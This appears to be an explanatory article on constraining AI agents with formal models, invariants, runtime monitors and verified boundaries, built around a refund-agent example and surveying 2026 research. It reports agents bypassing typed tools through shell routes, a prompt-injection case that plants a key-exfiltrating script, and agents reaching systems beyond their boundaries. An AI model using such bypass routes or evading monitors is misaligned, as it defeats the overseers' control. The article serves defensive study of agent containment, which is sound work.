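# Limiting what an AI agent can change: invariants, proofs and runtime monitors

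## What it means to limit an agent to permitted changes

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on other systems, for example by calling software tools, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Much work on agent safety tries to improve the agent itself through training or instructions. Another approach leaves the agent as it is and limits what it can change. Engineers describe the agent's surroundings as a set of possible states, decide which changes from one state to another to permit, and put a mechanism between the agent and its surroundings that blocks all other changes. They can then try to prove that no sequence of permitted changes leads to a state they want to avoid.

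The ideas come from research on computer programs and computer security, and most are forty to sixty years old. They are attractive for agents because they don't require an explanation of how the agent reaches its decisions. However, a proof covers only the system as someone described it. Harm can still occur if the real system differs from that description, and more mathematics cannot remove this weakness.

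### The refund agent

Suppose a shop holds 100 dollars in a bank account and lets an agent approve refunds. Each approval adds an amount to a queue, and no money moves until the bank later pays out the whole queue. One customer may also still dispute an earlier card payment of 40 dollars. If that happens, the bank takes the 40 dollars back out of the account, which is called a chargeback.

Three numbers describe this system. The balance in dollars is b, the sum approved but not yet paid is q, and c is 1 while the chargeback may still come and 0 afterwards. Their values at one moment make up the *state*, and the system starts with b = 100, q = 0 and c = 1. An *action* is something the agent asks to have done, and this agent can ask for only one thing, approve(x), where x is any positive whole number of dollars. A *transition* is one change from a state to the next, whether the agent or something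 else causes it. The refund system has these:

- approve(x): q rises by x;
- settle: b falls by q, and q becomes 0;
- charge back: b falls by 40, and c becomes 0. This can happen only while c = 1.

The agent controls neither of the bank's moves. The shop's only requirement is that b never falls below 0, and the following run violates it.

| Step | Caused by | b | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 100 | 0 | 1 |
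| approve(70) | agent | 100 | 70 | 1 |
| settle | bank | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| charge back | bank | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in this run looks reckless. The refund is smaller than the balance, the balance stays positive until the end, and the bank takes the step that breaks the requirement. By then the money is gone and there is no action left to refuse. If the customer had not disputed the payment, the account would have held 30 dollars and the shop would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

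### The formal definition

The computer scientist Lamport (2008), in *Computation and State Machines*, defines systems of this kind with ordinary set theory. A transition system consists of:

- a set S of states;
- a set I of initial states, contained in S;
- a set A of labels for the things that can happen;
- a set N of triples (s, α, t), the transition relation. A triple belongs to N when α can take the system from state s to state t.

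Lamport calls every label in A an action. When a system includes an agent, it helps to use "action" only for the agent's requests and to call settlement and the chargeback "events".

In the refund system, S contains every combination of a whole number b, a whole number q of at least 0, and a c that is 0 or 1. Negative values of b have to be in the set. A model without them would satisfy the shop's requirement by definition and would reveal nothing about the account. I contains the single state (100, 0, 1). To write down N, Lamport uses plain letters for the values before a step and primed letters for the values after it:

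- approve(x): x > 0, b′ = b, q′ = q + x, c′ = c
- settle: b′ = b − q, q′ = 0, c′ = c
- charge back: c = 1, b′ = b − 40, q′ = q, c′ = 0

Parts such as c′ = c are necessary even though they look redundant. A formula that leaves out c′ puts no limit on its value, so an approval could make a spent chargeback available again. The part c = 1 in the last line contains no primed letter. It restricts the states in which the step can occur, and Lamport calls it an enabling condition. An enabling condition on an agent's action is usually called a *guard*. So far, the only guard on approve(x) is that x must be positive.

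A run is a sequence of states that begins in I and in which every step belongs to N. A state is reachable if some run contains it. An *invariant* is a statement that is true in every reachable state. LibreTexts' *State Machines*, a textbook chapter for beginners, gives the example of a nuclear reactor whose temperature never exceeds the threshold for a meltdown. The refund system already has some invariants: b never exceeds 100, because every transition lowers it or leaves it unchanged, and q is never negative. The shop's requirement, b ≥ 0, is not an invariant, because it is false in the last state in the table, which is reachable.

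Whoever writes such a model must choose what to include in the state and what counts as one step, because the mathematics does not settle either. Lamport (2008), in *Computer Science and State Machines*, complains that computer scientists overlook parts of a system for which their programming language has no name. The pending chargeback could be overlooked in this way. An interface for approving refunds could easily show b and q but omit c, and a model with the same omission could not describe the run above. Lamport also points out that errors in concurrent programs often arise when what the programmer takes for a single step is really several, and another activity occurs between them. The refund model treats approve(x) as one indivisible step. If the real software reads q, adds x and writes the sum back separately, one of two simultaneous approvals could overwrite the other, and q would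 understate what the shop owes. Such discrepancies are part of the *model gap*, the difference between the modelled environment and the real one.

### Why the agent's reasoning can stay unknown

The relation N contains approve(x) for every positive x, in every state. It doesn't specify which x the agent will pick, or why. Lamport treats the input of an ordinary computer similarly, as an instruction that sets a memory location to an arbitrary value. A statement that holds for all runs of such a system therefore holds for a careful agent, a confused one, and one that an attacker has taken over through a planted instruction. The drawback is that the system has to withstand every choice the model allows, including those a sensible agent would hardly ever make.

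Limiting the agent means removing transitions from N. The remaining transitions are *permitted*, or "lawful" in a sense unrelated to legislation. A *policy* is the written set of rules that defines which transitions are permitted. A *monitor* is the component that applies the policy by checking each proposed action before it takes effect, then allowing, refusing or altering it. In practice, the policy strengthens the guard on approve(x). That guard can refer to x and the recorded state, but it need not refer to the agent's intentions. The shop's monitor can remove only approvals in this way. Settlement and the chargeback stay in N whatever the policy contains, because the bank's actions do not pass through the monitor.

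The proof holds regardless of how the agent reasons, but it covers only what the model includes. The refund model has no variable for customers. If an agent sends 30 dollars to the wrong person, b, q and c end up with the same values as after a correct refund, so a proof that b ≥ 0 doesn't rule out the mistake. The difference between the written rules and what the people responsible want is called the *requirement gap*.

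### Safety and liveness

System requirements fall into two kinds that call for different methods. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the balance falling below 0. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the bank paying every approved refund.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the system stops, and a property P as a set of such runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The four states of the table are such a beginning, because the run contains a balance of −10 whatever the account does afterwards. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in P. However long the bank has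 delayed a payment, it may still settle next, so no finite record shows a violation. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples is total correctness, which combines the safety property that a program never finishes with a wrong answer and the liveness property that it finishes.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement, which says that something must eventually happen, into a safety requirement, whose violation can be seen at a definite time. If the bank must pay within three days, a violation is visible on the fourth day.

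A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, so these properties are a flawed goal on their own. A monitor that refused every approval would keep the shop's balance at 100 dollars, or at 60 after the chargeback, but no customer would ever get a refund. Less extreme monitors can also prevent useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for language-model agents. In one study of agents that carry out transactions with tools, run-time checks stopped 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule, because they turned to other unsafe ways of reaching the goal. The reviewers note that this finding needs independent replication, but it is at least a reason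 to measure how much useful work a monitor allows.

### Proof before deployment and enforcement at run time

Engineers can establish a safety property by examining the system before it runs, or by monitoring it as it runs and intervening. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) distinguishes the two by the information each uses. A theorem prover uses a description of the system and covers all its possible executions. A run-time monitor, in Schneider's sense, uses only the steps taken so far and the one about to happen, and it intervenes when that step would break the policy. Because such a monitor must decide from a finite record, it can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those.

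Unlike testing, a proof covers the runs nobody thought to try. A shop that tested its agent for a month in which no chargeback occurred would have learned nothing about the run in the table. But a proof depends on premises. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare wrote that a proved program is correct provided that the implementation of the programming language obeys the axioms used in the proof.

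For agents, proof and monitoring are usually used together, and the proof need not be about the agent. It can show that if every approval satisfies a certain guard, then b ≥ 0 in every reachable state, whatever the bank does. The monitor ensures that each approval satisfies the guard. If the guard is too weak, the balance can still fall below zero even when every approval satisfies it.

### Origins

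The proof method dates back to Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). Floyd attached a statement to each connection in a program's flowchart and required that, for every command, if the statement before it was true, the statement after it would be true as well. If the first statement is true when the program starts, it follows by induction on the number of commands executed that each later statement is true when the program reaches it. To prove that a program stops, a liveness property, Floyd used a separate argument about a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. Floyd credited earlier ideas of Perlis and Gorn, and *Fifty years of Hoare's logic* also counts Alan Turing among the predecessors. Hoare adapted the method from flowcharts to program text and added a rule for loops. If each pass through a loop keeps a statement true, the statement stays true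 after any number of passes. An agent that acts repeatedly poses the same problem, because a statement must stay true however many actions the agent takes. Lamport later showed that the Floyd–Hoare method is a special case of reasoning about state machines with an *inductive invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted transition keeps true whenever it already holds.

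The runtime monitor has a separate origin. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely, even if a malicious user could write and run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out an expert panel's solution, the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The panel required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that it check every access, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. It found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed all three requirements: the system had been broken into in a number of penetration exercises, suspended its memory checks while working on a user's behalf, and had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The panel also asked for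 a proof that the model was secure and, separately, a demonstration that the machine matched the model, but it did not require users' programs to be trustworthy.

Researchers have recently replaced that malicious user with a language model. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) cite Anderson for their threat model, in which an attacker may influence everything the agent reads but cannot bypass the monitor or rewrite its policy. The monitor suspends each tool call the agent proposes, computes the state that would follow, and checks that state against the policy. It allows the call if the state complies, and otherwise blocks it and tells the agent why. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on such agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short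 horizons.

The refund agent shows why that horizon matters. Suppose the monitor's policy is the shop's requirement, b ≥ 0, and the agent proposes approve(70). The resulting state would have b = 100, q = 70 and c = 1, which satisfies the policy, so the monitor allows the approval. The bank can then overdraw the account in two moves. A *shield*, a monitor that also refuses actions after which a violation could no longer be prevented, would have to refuse the approval, even though the account still holds the full 100 dollars.

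## Drawing the boundary that every change must cross

A monitor that refuses approve(70) protects the shop only if the agent has no other way to reach the account. If the program that runs the agent also holds the password to the refund database, the agent, or an attacker steering it, could write a refund into the queue directly. That refund would bypass the monitor, and the monitor's value of q would be wrong from then on. Engineers therefore have to list everything the agent can affect, and route every change to it through one interface, the *boundary*, before they write any rules.

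This list is usually longer than the agent's list of tools. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) sort a coding agent's outside effects by what they reach: data that outlasts the session, such as the user's files; other parties, such as a web service; and the person who set the task. Some effects are delayed. In one of their examples, an agent follows instructions planted in a setup guide and writes a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Writing the file does no damage, but when the script runs, it tries to send out a private key. For the refund agent, the list would cover the queue, the database behind it, every file, password and network connection open to the agent's process, and the messages it can send to customers.

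A boundary of *typed actions* gives the agent a fixed set of named operations, each with arguments of a stated kind. In the refund system, x must be a positive whole number, so approve(−70) is not an action and no rule has to forbid it. Many agents receive their operations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for publishing a service's operations and the arguments each one takes.

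### Three demands on the monitor

Anderson's three requirements for a monitor apply to whatever component guards this boundary. It must always be invoked, be tamper-proof and be small enough to check completely. These requirements don't cover the rules the monitor enforces, so it can meet all three and still enforce a useless policy.

For an agent with tools, "always invoked" is the hardest requirement to meet. Anderson noted that if the checks stop for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor that sits between a language model and its tools and evaluates every tool request. ARM meets the requirement because the paper assumes a deployment with no other path to the tools. Hempel and colleagues object that this makes complete checking an assumption about the deployment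 rather than a property of the mechanism. A monitor at the tool layer checks only the actions an agent declares, and a script that the agent writes and runs can open files and connections without going through it.

Agents take such side routes even when nobody attacks them. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had coding agents carry out one task on a private code repository, with 44 typed operations in some runs and only a command line in others. The agents frequently ignored the interface they were supposed to use. To keep the two conditions separate, the experimenters gave the repository credential only to the server behind the typed tools, so attempts to bypass those tools from the agent's command line failed visibly. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026)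 likewise keep the credential behind their monitor. They add that hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the tool still responds to calls.

A tamper-proof monitor must keep its code, its rules and the information that determines which rules apply out of the agent's reach. ARM runs in a separate process from the model. Hempel and colleagues place their monitor on the host machine, outside the agent's virtual machine. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call so that the agent can't escape stricter rules by claiming a different identity.

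The mechanism must be small because nobody can certify checks they cannot examine in full. This is also a reason not to use a second language model as the monitor. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) note that such reviewers are probabilistic and vulnerable to planted instructions, so they cannot provide a formal guarantee. Hempel and colleagues consult a language model by default, but only about effects that the written policy leaves undecided. Their guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor holds even if that model is always wrong.

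### The agent as an arbitrary source of actions

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that a boundary of typed actions holds whatever the agent does. They verify the agentic framework, the software that receives a language model's output, carries out the requested actions and returns the results. Nobody can currently prove much about the model's behavior, but the framework is conventional code, so decades-old methods of program verification apply to it.

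They write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the Dafny code, the AI is a procedure with return type Action and no body. Since nothing specifies which action it returns, the verifier accepts the surrounding program only if it is safe for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this technique *havoc*. The refund model already does this by allowing approve(x) for every positive x in every state.

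The proof treats an agent as any function that chooses the next action from the history so far. The agent may choose at random, because once its random choices are fixed, it produces a sequence of actions, and the proof covers all sequences. The proof does not cover output that never becomes an Action. A parser has to turn the model's text into a value of the right type, and Moon and Varshney trust the parser to do so.

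### The refinement theorem

The argument compares two transition systems that receive the same actions. The *model* briefly describes the boundary, and the *implementation* describes in detail how the framework operates. Each step produces a *boundary event*, the effect that leaves the framework. If the framework rejects an action, the event has no effect. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state s before the step, the action a, the event e and the state s′ afterwards. An invariant is the special case in which Π does not depend on a or e.

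The theorem assumes that someone has defined which states and which events of the two systems correspond, and has shown the following:

- Whatever sequence of actions arrives, every step of the model satisfies the model's policy.
- The initial states correspond.
- If two states correspond and the implementation takes a step on action a, the model can take a step on the same a, with a corresponding event and a corresponding next state.
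- If a step of the model satisfies the model's policy, the matching step of the implementation satisfies the implementation's policy.

It follows that every step of the implementation satisfies its policy, whichever agent supplies the actions.

The proof covers any agent and any run of the implementation. The initial states of the implementation and the model correspond, so the model has a step that matches the implementation's first step, and the resulting states correspond too. Repeating this for each later step builds a run of the model with the same actions. The model is safe for all sequences of actions, so this run is safe, and by the last condition each step of the implementation is safe too.

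In the refund system, the implementation might store one database record for each unpaid refund, while the model has only the number q. The two states correspond when the records add up to q. Adding a record of 70 dollars then matches approve(70), which raises q from 0 to 70. The definition lets one action have several possible outcomes, and the bank's moves could be modeled that way. If the policy is b ≥ 0 and the only guard is x > 0, the first condition fails because the model itself contains the run that ends at −10 dollars, which a more careful implementation would not fix.

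### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about modeled events. To apply it to a real system, Moon and Varshney assume, but do not prove, *effect exclusivity*, which means that every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. Direct calls to Python functions, open access to files or the network, and faults in the underlying software can all make this assumption false, as would the stray database password in the shop.

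In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed incidents in which agents reached systems outside an intended boundary. Hempel and colleagues also point to agents that compromised infrastructure far outside their task.

Moon and Varshney trace any failure of a deployed system to one of three causes. The first is a failed refinement proof, which Dafny detects. Dafny does not detect the other two, which are an effect that bypasses the modeled events (a form of model gap) and a policy that omits something people wanted (the requirement gap).

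They also argue that their guarantee, unlike one that depends on training, does not weaken as AI systems become more capable. This holds for the theorem, which already covers every sequence of actions, but it is less convincing for a deployment. A more capable agent would presumably be better at finding an effect that the engineers left off their list or a flaw in the layers below. For this reason, Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, software that confines the whole process.

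### What the PocketFlow proof covers

They applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge with the matching label to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action and a policy with three rules:

- the agent may read only files inside a workspace folder;
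- it may call only tools on a fixed list;
- it may not exceed a maximum number of steps.

Dafny accepted the proof, which Moon and Varshney believe is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. The Dafny compiler then translated the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney gave the Python code a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

These rules are limited. The second restricts which tool the agent calls but not its arguments, so if approve were on the shop's list, the policy would allow both approve(70) and approve(7000). In the Dafny theorem, the first rule requires a file's path to start with the workspace's path. If this check only compares text, a path that starts in the workspace and then leaves through its parent folder would also pass, unless other code resolves the path first.

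Language models wrote most of the formal material, which brings in another danger. A specification can be so weak that any program satisfies it, and the proof then succeeds without establishing anything. Moon and Varshney took two precautions. They kept the implementation hidden from the language model while it derived the safety property, so that it could not simply describe what the code already did. They also put each specification through three checks, which they call gates:

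- The Dafny code must parse and pass type checking within 30 seconds.
- If the pipeline strips the inductive invariant down to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the supporting proofs, verification must fail.
- If a language model inserts a plausible modeling error into the proof file, verification must also fail.

Across four runs on two small agent programs, every specification passed, and Dafny verified each path through the programs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The second program retrieved documents, but the template for safety properties had no variable for the documents it read. When Moon and Varshney lifted the restriction that kept the language model from seeing the code, the model left the template's list of tool calls empty throughout. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the permitted list was then true because no tool calls were recorded. All three checks passed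 even though nothing constrained the program's reading of documents. With the restriction in place, the model used the tool-call list to represent document reads, so the rule applied to them. Moon and Varshney conclude that the checks are necessary but not sufficient, and propose another to confirm that each safety statement applies to at least one reachable case.

They also admit that the policy can refer only to actions, events and states, so it cannot require that an agent tell the truth. A refund agent could promise a customer 500 dollars in a message without breaking such a policy. They acknowledge too that the theorem uses a description of the implementation that omits concurrency, timing and hardware behavior, so this type of proof would miss a fault in which one of two simultaneous approvals overwrites the other. They have not shown that the method scales to frameworks with dozens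 of kinds of action.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for a proof to apply to the running system. For the PocketFlow proof, each layer below the framework adds to the trusted base.

| Layer | What must hold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | It expresses what people want | trusted |
| Action interface | No effect bypasses it, and the parser supplies only valid actions | assumed |
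| Framework loop | It emits only permitted events | proved |
| Dafny verifier and compiler | They accept only valid proofs and translate the code faithfully | trusted, with tests of the output |
| Python runtime | It executes the translated code correctly | outside the theorem |
| Operating system and sandbox | They keep the process away from everything else | outside the theorem |
| Hardware | It computes and stores correctly | outside the theorem |

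The lower layers are far larger than the part with the proof. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program gain extra privileges. It had been present for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it in April 2026. Anderson's panel had seen the same problem earlier. It wanted either compilers to be certified free of hidden entry points or their output to be checked independently, and it assumed that the hardware worked.

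Other recent systems also depend on trusted components. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorization monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, but it still relies on a trusted compiler and runtime, and the application must describe each tool and its effects correctly. If an attacker compromises an address directory, the monitor can apply its rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person. Sistla and colleagues trust the operating system kernel, the component that traces a program's requests to the kernel, the file and network layers, their own inference of what each command did, and the proof assistant Lean with its compiler and runtime.

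Engineers can also move the boundary to a lower level. Hempel and colleagues put it around a whole virtual machine, where a tool call and a script both appear as the same file and network operations. Even if the agent, its tools and its framework are hostile, they then can't escape the monitor. But the virtual machine software and the host computer join the trusted base, and the monitor has to work with less meaningful events. Where the framework received approve(70), the monitor would receive a request to the bank's server and would have to reconstruct the amount before applying a rule to it.

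### Narrow tools or a shell

A *shell* is a program that runs whatever command it receives, including programs the agent has just written. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts command-line tools, which grant full capability by default, with MCP connections, which expose only the operations someone has declared. Anderson's panel similarly thought a secure system was feasible on existing machines if users could only submit queries or transactions, but not if they could write general programs.

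A shell can also be a typed action, such as run(command), where the command is any text. The refinement theorem still applies, but Moon and Varshney warn that the guarantee is then reduced to what can be guaranteed about the shell. The proof shows only that each command passed the policy's test, and a command's effects are hard to predict from its text. A narrow interface gives a stronger guarantee because the agent cannot express most harmful actions.

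An agent limited to a fixed set of tools also cannot take many useful actions. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with either a published set of MCP tools or a terminal from which they could write code against the platform directly. The success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were as follows.

| Business platform | Number of typed tools | With typed tools | With a terminal |
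|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6% | 67.6% |

In one task, an agent found the tablet computer it was supposed to order but had no tool for doing so, so it filed a support ticket and failed. The researchers, all at ServiceNow, used publicly available tool sets without extending them. The figures therefore measure the effect of missing operations, and a shop that needs only refunds could avoid most of that effect with one well-made tool. When the two interfaces offer the same capabilities, neither consistently performs better. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with typed tools and 56.7 with a command line on simulated household tasks, but 64.4 with typed tools and 59.5 with a command line on simulated shopping.

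Enforcing rules at the boundary also reduces the useful work that agents complete. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested their monitor on simulated business systems. The rate of runs with a forbidden disclosure or effect fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, while the share of requests that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost work had broken the rules, and the share of tasks completed both safely and usefully rose by about 22 percentage points. A lower boundary can also block useful work. A strict version of the monitor by Hempel and colleagues, which refused every effect it could not confirm was allowed under the policy, completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The full version, which uses a language model to decide doubtful cases, completed 85.1% on the benchmark AgentDojo.

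The ERPNext result suggests a middle course. Its seven tools came closest to the terminal because they could create, read, change or delete any type of record. But with tools this general, the rules have to make distinctions that narrower tools would build into the interface. If the shop's agent had one tool for changing any record, the monitor would have to determine from the arguments which changes add to the refund queue, and by how much.

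## Choosing rules that a monitor can enforce

A boundary lets the monitor refuse a change, but someone still has to specify which changes to refuse. Some sensible requirements cannot be turned into such rules. Whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends largely on whether spotting a violation requires looking at one state, one step, a whole run, or several runs together.

### Four kinds of rule

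The shop could adopt one rule of each kind:

- About a single state: the queue never holds more than 100 dollars, so q ≤ 100.
- About a transition: no single approval exceeds 50 dollars, so q′ − q ≤ 50.
- About the history: the agent makes at most three approvals between one settlement and the next.
- About several possible histories: the answer one customer gets doesn't depend on whether another customer can still dispute a payment.

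A rule about states cannot replace the 50-dollar limit, because the state (100, 70, 1) can result from approve(70), which breaks the limit, or from two approvals of 35 dollars, which stay within it. A monitor that checks each step separately cannot enforce the limit of three approvals, because the fourth approval of 10 dollars looks the same as the first.

Engineers can get around this by adding a variable to the state. If n counts the approvals since the last settlement, the history rule becomes the guard n < 3 on approve(x). No extra variable can make the rule about customers' answers enforceable in this way, because checking that rule also requires evidence from a run that didn't take place.

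The first three rules don't protect the account, even together. Two approvals of 50 dollars satisfy all of them. Settlement then brings the balance to 0, and the chargeback brings it to −40.

### System Z

Rules about single states are the easiest to write and check. The most widely accepted security model of the 1980s defined a secure system by them alone. Bell and LaPadula had designed it for computers on which people with different clearances share files. A state in their model records the security level of every person and file, a table of permissions, and who currently has access to what. The state is secure if it meets three conditions:

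- nobody has read or write access to a file above their clearance;
- nobody working at a high level can write to a file at a lower level, which would let secrets leak downwards;
- the table permits every current access.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes System Z, which meets this definition but protects nothing. It starts in a secure state and has only one type of action. When anyone requests any kind of access to a file, the system lowers every person and file to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants access.

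Suppose a clerk with no clearance asks to read a top-secret file. The state before the request is secure because the clerk has no access to the file. Afterwards the clerk is reading the file, but this state is also secure because the clerk and the file are both at the lowest level and the table permits the access. The fault is entirely in the step between the two states, which lowered the file's level.

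Bell and LaPadula had backed their model with a "Basic Security Theorem", under which a system is secure exactly when it starts in a secure state and no action creates a forbidden access or leaves one in place. System Z meets these conditions. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, had already pointed out that the theorem also holds for models that are obviously not secure. Its proof is an induction over steps, which works for any definition of a secure state and so cannot show that the definition is a good one. Similarly, a proof that an agent's actions preserve an invariant does not show that the invariant is a good one.

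Some defenders answered that the model implicitly included a "tranquility principle", which forbids changing the level of a file in use. McLean replied that the published model did not contain this principle and that one of Bell and LaPadula's own example rules violated it. He also thought that a model allowing no exceptions to the principle would be too restrictive to be practical.

McLean's own answer was to constrain the steps as well as the states. In his version, no single action may both grant an access and change a level. This excludes System Z, whose one action does both. The same outcome is still possible in two steps if someone first lowers the level of a file that nobody has open, and a clerk whom the table permits to read it then opens it. McLean recognized this weakness and suggested that a model might need a security officer with a special right to downgrade files.

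Rules about steps are not enough on their own either, because the system also has to start in an acceptable state. If the shop installs its monitor when the queue already holds 150 dollars, the next settlement will take the account to −50 even if the monitor refuses every further approval.

The refund agent could have the same flaw as System Z. Suppose the shop requires every queued refund above 50 dollars to carry a mark showing that an employee has reviewed it. If the agent has an action that both sets the mark and queues the refund, every state satisfies the rule even if no employee has reviewed the refund. The shop needs a rule about the step itself that allows only an employee to set the mark.

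### Well-formed transactions

Clark and Wilson proposed a design along these lines in 1987 for commercial records, where false entries usually matter more than leaks. Users can change the records only by running *well-formed transactions*, which are procedures that someone has certified will keep valid records valid. Double-entry bookkeeping works this way, since every entry in one account requires a matching entry in another. The system also keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and a person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

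System Z satisfies the requirement that changes turn valid records into valid records, so that requirement is not enough by itself. Clark and Wilson's design adds protection by restricting changes to a short list of procedures, having a person examine each one before it joins the list, and dividing the procedures among different users. In the shop, approving a refund and marking it as reviewed would be two procedures, and the agent would have permission to run only the first. The typed actions described above already provide the list, so the design adds the examination and the division of procedures among users.

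### Security automata

A rule about the history requires the monitor to keep some record of the past. Schneider showed how to write such a rule as a *security automaton*, a small abstract machine that reads the run one step at a time. It consists of:

- a countable set Q of automaton states;
- a set Q₀ of initial states, contained in Q;
- a set I of input symbols, one for each kind of step the monitor can observe;
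- a transition function δ, which takes an automaton state and an input symbol and gives the set of states the automaton may move to.

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the agent and tracks every state the automaton could be in. Before each step, it applies δ to those states. If this gives at least one next state, the monitor allows the step and tracks the new states. If the result is the empty set, the step would break the rule, so the monitor halts the agent.

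One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A similar rule for an agent is "no upload after reading a secret". It needs an automaton with two states, "clean" before the agent reads a secret and "exposed" afterwards. The automaton starts in "clean", and the table gives its next state.

| Current state | Agent reads a secret | Agent uploads | Agent does anything else |
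|---|---|---|---|
| clean | exposed | clean | clean |
| exposed | exposed | none: halt | exposed |

Suppose the agent uploads a price list, reads a password file, writes a report and then tries to upload the report. The first upload leaves the automaton in "clean". Reading the password file moves it to "exposed", where it stays while the agent writes. The automaton has no transition for an upload from "exposed", so the monitor halts the agent before the report leaves. The two uploads may be identical requests, and only the automaton state distinguishes them.

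The automaton can enforce a rule only if its input symbols cover every action the rule is meant to restrict. Schneider warned that there might be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that the definition of sending has to include them all. For an agent, "upload" would have to cover an email attachment, a push to a code repository and a web request with data hidden in the address. If the definition omits one of these, the monitor can enforce the rule as written and still let the agent leak a secret.

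Such rules matter for agents because a series of acceptable calls can add up to a violation. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes video from a moving car. A rule required the agent to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before another tool used that estimate. The agent skipped the validation, but every call looked normal and the final output passed its format check. The paper's monitor checks each call against the whole run so far. On 152 labeled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. An automaton given the right rule and events doesn't miss violations or raise false alarms, so these errors presumably arise earlier, when software translates written requirements into rules and raw tool calls into events.

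### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider showed that if a monitor can only halt a run, every rule it can enforce is a safety property. Such a rule meets three conditions. First, whether a run breaks the rule must not depend on other runs, because the monitor sees only one. Second, if the beginning of a run breaks the rule, every continuation must break it too, because the program may stop before a later step repairs the violation. Third, a run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps, because the monitor can only reject a run after finitely many steps.

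A monitor can't enforce a liveness property, such as the rule that every approval must be followed by a message to the customer, by halting the agent. After approve(30), the run doesn't yet comply, but the next step could send the message. Halting the agent then would keep the customer from getting the message, and halting it before the approval would also stop runs that would have complied.

A halting monitor can come close if, once the agent has approved a refund, it refuses every action except sending the message. Schneider gives a similar rule, under which a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except deliver the service. Neither rule ensures that the required action happens, because the agent and the seller can still do nothing.

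Most monitors for language-model agents block a single call and let the agent try something else. This is more convenient than halting the agent, but Schneider argued that it does not make more rules enforceable. For example, the monitor of Li and colleagues immediately blocks a call if a required earlier step is missing, but it checks rules that require a later step only when the run ends and there are no calls left to block.

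Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much refusals can achieve. Their agents worked through projects whose steps depended on one another. A simulated user asked for steps out of order, changed the plan midway and mentioned finished work again. The agent had to carry out each step once, when asked, and only after the steps it depended on. Without extra reasoning at each turn, Qwen3-235B completed the following shares of 15-step projects without error.

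| What the agent received | Error-free projects |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| An instruction at each turn, derived from the recorded state | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus refusal of steps that violate the state | 98% |

The refusals stopped the agent from repeating finished steps or carrying out canceled ones. They could not make it perform steps it had skipped, which were among the remaining errors. When the model reasoned at each turn, adding refusals to the instructions no longer made a significant difference.

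Refusals also did harm when the monitor had to rely on judgement. In another test, acting at the right time depended on recognizing a cue in free text, and a smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone. Hard enforcement therefore suits rules that the monitor can check against reliable records, such as a record of which steps have been carried out.

### Edit automata

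A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the sequence of actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyzes monitors that can stop a program, suppress an action while letting the program continue, or insert an action that the program did not request. Such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

The rule about messages to customers is one of them. The monitor holds back each approval until the agent writes the message, then releases both.

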